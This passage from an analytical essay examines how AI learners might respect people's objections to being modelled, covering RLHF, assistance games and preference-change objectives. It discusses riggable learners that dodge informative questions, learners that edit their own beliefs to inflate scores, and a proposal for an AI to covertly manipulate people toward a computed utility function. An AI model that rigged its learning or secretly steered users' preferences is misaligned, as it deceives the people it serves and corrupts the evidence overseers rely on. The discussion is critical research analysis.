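A preference about the training procedure itself is even harder to recover. Suppose a rater would prefer that no machine learn from her, and this preference lowers the value she places on every answer by the same amount. Her objection doesn't affect her choices, so she gives the same ratings as someone who is delighted to help. Ouyang and colleagues note that their training objective ignores any constant added to all rewards, and they shift the rewards so that the contractors' example answers average zero. Armstrong's objector, who rejects whatever reward function a machine computes for her, could rate answers for a year without her ratings revealing her objection.

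She could refuse to take part, but then her ratings would be missing. If the 30% of users who most dislike being modelled decline, the remaining ratings will come from people who mind less. The participants in the memory and inference studies had agreed to let researchers use material from their ChatGPT histories, so those studies probably underestimate how many people object.

No published experiment seems to test directly what RLHF does with a self-referential preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closest, but its personalised answers differed in content as well as in what they revealed about the model's knowledge. A direct test would show people two answers with the same recommendation, one of which also tells them what they want. For some participants, that statement would come from a real inference about them, and for others it would be a stock phrase in the same words. If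 participants who knew which kind they had received rated the two differently, a reward model that takes only the prompt and the answer as input couldn't reproduce their ratings.

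## Which designs could respect these preferences?

Ratings won't reveal every objection to being modelled, so designers who want to respect such objections have to allow for them when they build the learner. Their proposals range from including the learner as a player in the model to abandoning preferences as the target.

### Making the learner a player

The game with paperclips and staples, from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is an example of an *assistance game*. In each round of such a game, the person takes an action, written a^H, and the robot takes an action, a^R. If s is the state, both receive the person's reward,

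$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here θ stands for fixed facts about what the person wants, which she knows and the robot has to infer.

This reward can represent some self-referential preferences, because the robot's own actions are among its inputs. If speaking counts as an action, θ can include how much Ana dislikes being told what she will drink. It can also include how much more Ruth values a chair she ordered herself. The robot can take such feelings into account before it is sure of them. Suppose an announcement would save Ana time worth 0.5 points, but there is a 30% chance she would lose 2 points from hearing it. On average she would lose 0.1 points, so the robot should stay silent.

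The reward function does not take the robot's beliefs as an input, so they matter only for practical reasons. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the pair can play optimally by responding only to the current state, the robot's belief about θ, and the person's own knowledge of θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the robot's belief is strategically relevant to the person because it may affect what the robot does. In this model, she would have no reason to care about a belief that never affected the robot's actions.

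Other recent versions also leave out this kind of concern. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preferences change from round to round but fixes the whole sequence before play begins, so the assistant can't affect it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has the person send the robot a message about her preferences and starts by assuming that payoffs don't depend directly on the message.

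A designer could add the robot's belief to the reward, but that would change the kind of game. Suppose Ana is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea, and her favourite is worth one point more to her than the other drink. She loses k points if the robot becomes certain which she prefers. If she always makes her favourite, one cup reveals her preference and she loses k. If she always makes coffee, the robot learns nothing from the cup, and she gives up one point only if she prefers tea, or half a point on average. Hiding her preference is therefore better on average when k is more than one half.

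The same cup of coffee reveals Ana's preference under one policy but tells the robot nothing about it under the other. Its value to Ana depends on what she would have done if she had preferred tea, so this is a psychological game. The solution also assumes that the robot knows which policy she is following, although she has not agreed on one with her loudspeaker. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the best pair of policies as the one that the human and robot could achieve with perfect coordination beforehand, and they warn that a real system would have to cope without that coordination.

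### Changing the belief to raise the score

A reward over augmented states, which include the learner's beliefs and announcements, could also let the learner raise its score by editing its own beliefs. Suppose Ana gains 3 points if the learner's best guess about why she drinks coffee is right. The learner assigns a 60% chance to the taste and a 40% chance to her needing the caffeine, so its guess is worth 1.8 points on average. If it could make itself certain that the reason is taste, and then score itself by that edited belief, it would count the full 3 points without understanding her any better.

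The learner can avoid this mistake by judging every plan with the belief it holds before carrying the plan out. Then the edited guess still has a 60% chance of being right, so the learner gains nothing by editing it. Asking Ana would be worth 3 points if she knows the answer and tells the truth. But this method doesn't stop the learner from buying such good beans that Ana starts drinking coffee for the taste, which would also be worth 3 points because it would make the guess true.

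For someone who wants privacy, changing the learner's belief may be the right response. If Ana doesn't want the learner to know why she drinks coffee, it can delete what it has inferred. But it might satisfy the formula without giving her privacy, for example by moving the inference to a file that the designers didn't count as part of its beliefs.

### Learning that the learner can't influence

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that infer a reward function while also trying to score well on it. In its main example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue. She can earn 10 points as a banker or 1 as a doctor, but only the career that the parent names will count. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she asks her mother, even if she loses a point for doing so under either reward function,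 because 9 is still more than 1. The paper calls such a learning process *riggable* because the learner's actions can push the expected result in a chosen direction.

They also simulated the example as a small grid in which an agent could visit either parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope. In one version both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent avoided them and went for the money. Because it hadn't asked, it still counted both careers as equally likely, which gave it a nominal score of 4.9. Its score under the doctor's reward function was −0.1. A household learner could likewise avoid asking Ana whether she objects to announcements if a "yes" would make its job harder.

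The researchers' remedy is to make the process *uninfluenceable*, so that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the learner can't change. Let μ be one possible environment, including how Ana would respond in it, and h the history of everything the learner has done and observed. The learner's conclusions must then have the form

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

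The history can change how likely the learner thinks each environment is. It can't change which reward function is right in a given environment.

Armstrong and colleagues show how to turn any learning process into one of this kind. Suppose a designer tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent can write that function itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by tampering. In the kitchen example, the learner would serve Ana whatever she would have chosen without a learner in the house. It then couldn't announce coffee, observe her making tea and conclude that she prefers tea.

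This remedy can still account for Ana's dislike of announcements. A reward function in this framework scores whole histories, including what the learner did, so it can subtract two points for each announcement. But the designers need evidence for that penalty, and if Ana has never lived with a learner, she may have no opinion about its announcements. Many self-referential preferences probably form only after someone has encountered the system they refer to. The counterfactual can also exclude good reasons for changing one's mind. If the learner truthfully tells Ana how caffeine affects her sleep and she decides to switch to tea, it will still give her coffee, because it follows what she would have chosen had it not been there.

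### When the learner can change what she wants

Carroll and colleagues ask whose judgement should count when an AI system changes what someone wants. Their question also applies to the loudspeaker. Suppose Ana loses 2 points from the first announcement, whatever she drinks. Each announcement raises her score for the next one by 0.1 points until, after 30 of them, she enjoys the announcements and gains 1 point from each. Silence always scores zero.

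| Whose judgement counts | Score for a year of daily announcements | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| Ana as she is at the start | −730 | Stays silent |
| Ana as she is each morning | +318.5 | Announces |
| Ana as she is at the end | +365 | Announces |
| Every Ana she could become, and each must like the plan at least as much as silence | From −730 to +365 | Stays silent |

If the learner goes by how Ana feels each morning, it has an incentive to wear her down. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement effectively do this, and that standard RLHF is closer to using her judgement at the end. A shorter planning horizon would help here, since the announcements only benefit the learner from the 47th morning. But Carroll and colleagues also give examples, such as clickbait, where a short horizon makes harmful influence more attractive because its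 later drawbacks fall outside the horizon.

The last row follows *ParetoUD*. It allows only plans that every reachable version of the person considers at least as good as the AI doing nothing. From those, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. Carroll and colleagues, who proposed it, compared it with seven other objectives. All eight either encouraged undesirable influence or were too cautious to be practical.

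Excessive caution is a problem because some influence is welcome. Suppose the loudspeaker reminds Ana to practise the piano instead. She resents the first twenty reminders but eventually loves playing. The numbers can be exactly the same, yet many people would want these reminders. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story this way can make the influence seem desirable, so we can't identify the right objective from the mathematics alone. Another of their objectives requires people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the AI. That prevents the learner from wearing Ana down, but it also rules out a tutor who gives a student a lasting interest in history.

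Adding Ana's changing preferences to the state doesn't solve the problem either, because the designer still has to decide which version of her judges each morning. Carroll and colleagues' model also can't directly express a wish such as "don't wear me down", because its reward functions score what happens but not the change from one set of preferences to another. Ana might accept an occasional announcement but strongly object to a plan to make her like announcements. Carroll and colleagues suggest that scoring such changes directly might capture personal autonomy better.

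### Keeping quiet

A learner can avoid provoking Ana by inferring what she wants and never mentioning it. This design is easy to build, but someone who objects to being modelled may be more disturbed by a machine that models her without telling her.

Silence also leaves mistakes uncorrected. If the learner wrongly infers that Ana needs caffeine, it may buy stronger beans for months before she finds out why. It can also still predict how she would react to an announcement. Gorman and Armstrong warn that the better an AI can predict people's reactions, the better it can manipulate them, and that people may suffer merely from suspecting that a system is exploiting their weaknesses.

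These preferences also conflict with openness. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI uses the October 2026 version of its Model Spec to ask its models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about. A learner could meet a modest version of this standard without announcing a forecast every morning. It could tell Ana once that it keeps a record of her drinks, explain what it uses the record for, and show her its conclusions if she asks, so that she hears a prediction only when she wants one. This still wouldn't satisfy the man who orders tea to falsify a sealed guess.

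If someone objects to any inference about her preferences, the learner would have to stop inferring them. It could instead follow an instruction she wrote herself, such as "make coffee on weekdays unless I say otherwise", but she would lose any help that depends on noticing things she hasn't mentioned.

### Offering options

Ruth wants to choose her own chair, so a learner that respects this preference would present options and let her decide. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which restricting people's choices made a task feel less autonomous and less meaningful, even when they performed better. Participants in its own study tended to prefer AI advisers that reasoned as they did, but this preference weakened when they considered the same advisers for more autonomous roles. The roles also involved different tasks, so the change may not be due to autonomy alone. The paper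 suggests that people's willingness to delegate may also depend on who is responsible for the outcome and whether they can review or correct what the AI does.

The learner still has to decide what goes on the list, and it can use the list to steer Ana, as with the arranged page of chairs. Even a list that isn't meant to steer her can reveal what the learner predicts. If it puts the drinks it expects her to like at the top, she may notice and skip the first one for that reason.

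Both problems shrink if the learner doesn't use its prediction to build the list. It could sort drinks alphabetically, or let Ruth filter chairs by price and material and show her every match. She would then benefit less from what the learner has learned. This hardly matters with three drinks, but she may want a recommendation when there are four hundred chairs, and the learner can give one when she asks.

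Some people would rather not choose at all, like the quarter of Freundt and colleagues' participants who paid to have a stranger decide. For them, choosing from a list is a chore. The learner could ask each person once which kinds of decision she wants to make herself, and ask again only when a new kind comes up.

### Building the result together

In his 2019 agenda, Armstrong credits Tim Genewein with suggesting that the person could help construct her own utility function. The AI might draft the function and refine it through further conversations with her. If Ana changes a draft that gives routine more weight than novelty, the final version is partly her own work and may feel less imposed.

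However, Armstrong and colleagues later concluded that a learning process that people can modify while running will almost certainly be riggable. The learner decides which questions to ask, how to word them and when to stop. If it also benefits from simple answers, it has a reason to ask the questions that produce them. The agenda warns that more interaction with the questioner can create more extreme preferences, so it relies on brief hypothetical questions that don't put the person in an unusual frame of mind.

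Separating the interviewer from the assistant could reduce the conflict. Ana could work on the draft with an interviewer that gains nothing from her answers, and the assistant would start only when she had finished. As with an envelope sealed before the agent was switched on, the assistant can't influence what she writes.

The separation weakens if she revises the draft every year, because by then the assistant has been living with her. An assistant that plans beyond the next revision could spend the year making her easier to please. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about periodically retraining a reward model. Once a system has changed what someone wants, that person may ask for more of the same. To avoid this, the assistant would have to aim only at this year's draft, and even then it could change her by accident.

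Participation also doesn't help someone who rejects any computed account of her values. The most a designer can do is make the assistant useful to her without one.

### Steering people towards acceptance

Armstrong also considers a less open solution, in which the AI subtly manipulates the person's preferences towards the computed utility function. He writes that designers might want this if they were confident that the function was safe. When a reader of the agenda asked why anyone would want that, Armstrong replied that human preferences are inconsistent, so people who heard the AI's version of their preferences would probably insist on a slightly different one.

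A learner rigs the learning process when it changes its conclusion to one that is easier to act on. It steers when it keeps its conclusion and changes the person to match. This difference disappears if a learner that steers keeps learning from the person afterwards, because her new answers will confirm whatever it steered her towards. Her later approval would then be poor evidence that the original conclusion was right.

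A reader in the same discussion asked why the AI shouldn't let people rebel and change the utility function if that is what they think they want. People might learn from experience that being capricious with the AI doesn't serve them well. The reader also warned that people who discovered the manipulation might rebel even more and trust the AI less.

The risk of discovery grows with time. If Ana has a 1% chance of noticing each month, she has a 45% chance of noticing within five years. She would then have a much better reason to reject the learner's conclusions than she had at first. Success would also be a problem, because the proposal works by removing the preference it was supposed to respect. ParetoUD would forbid it if Ana, as she is now, would rather have no AI than one that secretly changes her. Armstrong expects people's other preferences to stop an AI from forcibly rewriting them,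 but it is hard to see why those preferences would rule out force but allow a method that works only because nobody notices it.

### Standards in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences. They propose that the people a system affects should negotiate and agree on standards suited to its role, and that the system should meet those standards. A general-purpose assistant, for example, should aim to be a good assistant in roughly the sense that someone can be a good doctor or teacher.

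This changes how the learner responds to Ana's defiance. A learner that maximises her estimated reward should hide the kettle once it infers that her defiance is more likely a bias than a value. A good assistant wouldn't hide a kettle from an adult over her choice of hot drink, and it could follow that rule without learning whether her defiance is a bias or a value. Armstrong's objector may also find the rule easier to accept, because it limits what the machine may do and makes no claim about what she values.

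But general standards fit some people badly. A rule against telling people what they will choose protects Ana but disappoints Felix, who enjoys going along with the loudspeaker. To make exceptions, the assistant has to find out who wants them, which means inferring preferences again. People may also disagree about what a good assistant does, especially when the company that makes it profits from knowing its customers well.

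*Constructive Alignment* keeps an estimate of the person's well-being as the goal, but limits how the system may change her while pursuing it. One limit is on its total influence. Let θₜ describe her preferences at time t, π the system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy for comparison, such as intervening as little as possible. With d measuring the distance between two sets of preferences, the system must satisfy

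$$\sum_{t} d\big(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

B is the total amount of influence allowed. A second limit caps the distance at any one time.

That cap could stop the learner from wearing Ana down. If her feelings about announcements can move by at most one point, the learner has to stop while she still loses a point from each. No announcement it is allowed to make would benefit her, so it does better to stay silent. Another constraint requires that the person endorse the result when she looks back on it. On its own, this would let the learner wear Ana down, because she likes the announcements by the end of the year. A third constraint forbids the learner from making her factual beliefs less accurate, which would rule out falsely announcing tea so that she chooses coffee.

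The framework depends on choices it leaves open, such as the baseline and the size of B. For a tutoring system, the suggested baseline is a human tutor, since a good tutor is supposed to influence students. A baseline of no intervention is acknowledged to fail when someone's existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction. The framework models what the person believes about the world but doesn't separately represent what the system believes about her. If she minds being known, that would count only if the general estimate of her well-being included it.

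Companies already train models on written principles. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, organises the company's guidance around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that followed this principle would have a reason to show Ruth how well each chair supports her back and let her choose, even if nobody had measured how many points choosing was worth to her.

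The same update explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer, so it asks models to respect people's agency while drawing conclusions about them. OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text and that it is exploring training methods to help them absorb the principles, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

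Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that several considerations already support the answers in many of the new examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Self-referential preferences can easily produce a difficult case. Suppose Ana tells a chatbot to stop working out what she likes, and a week later asks it which coffee to buy. Its memory contains the answer. If it uses that memory, it ignores her request, but if it recommends beans as it would to a stranger, she may get worse coffee. It could ask whether she wants it to use the stored information, but the question would remind her that it still has it.
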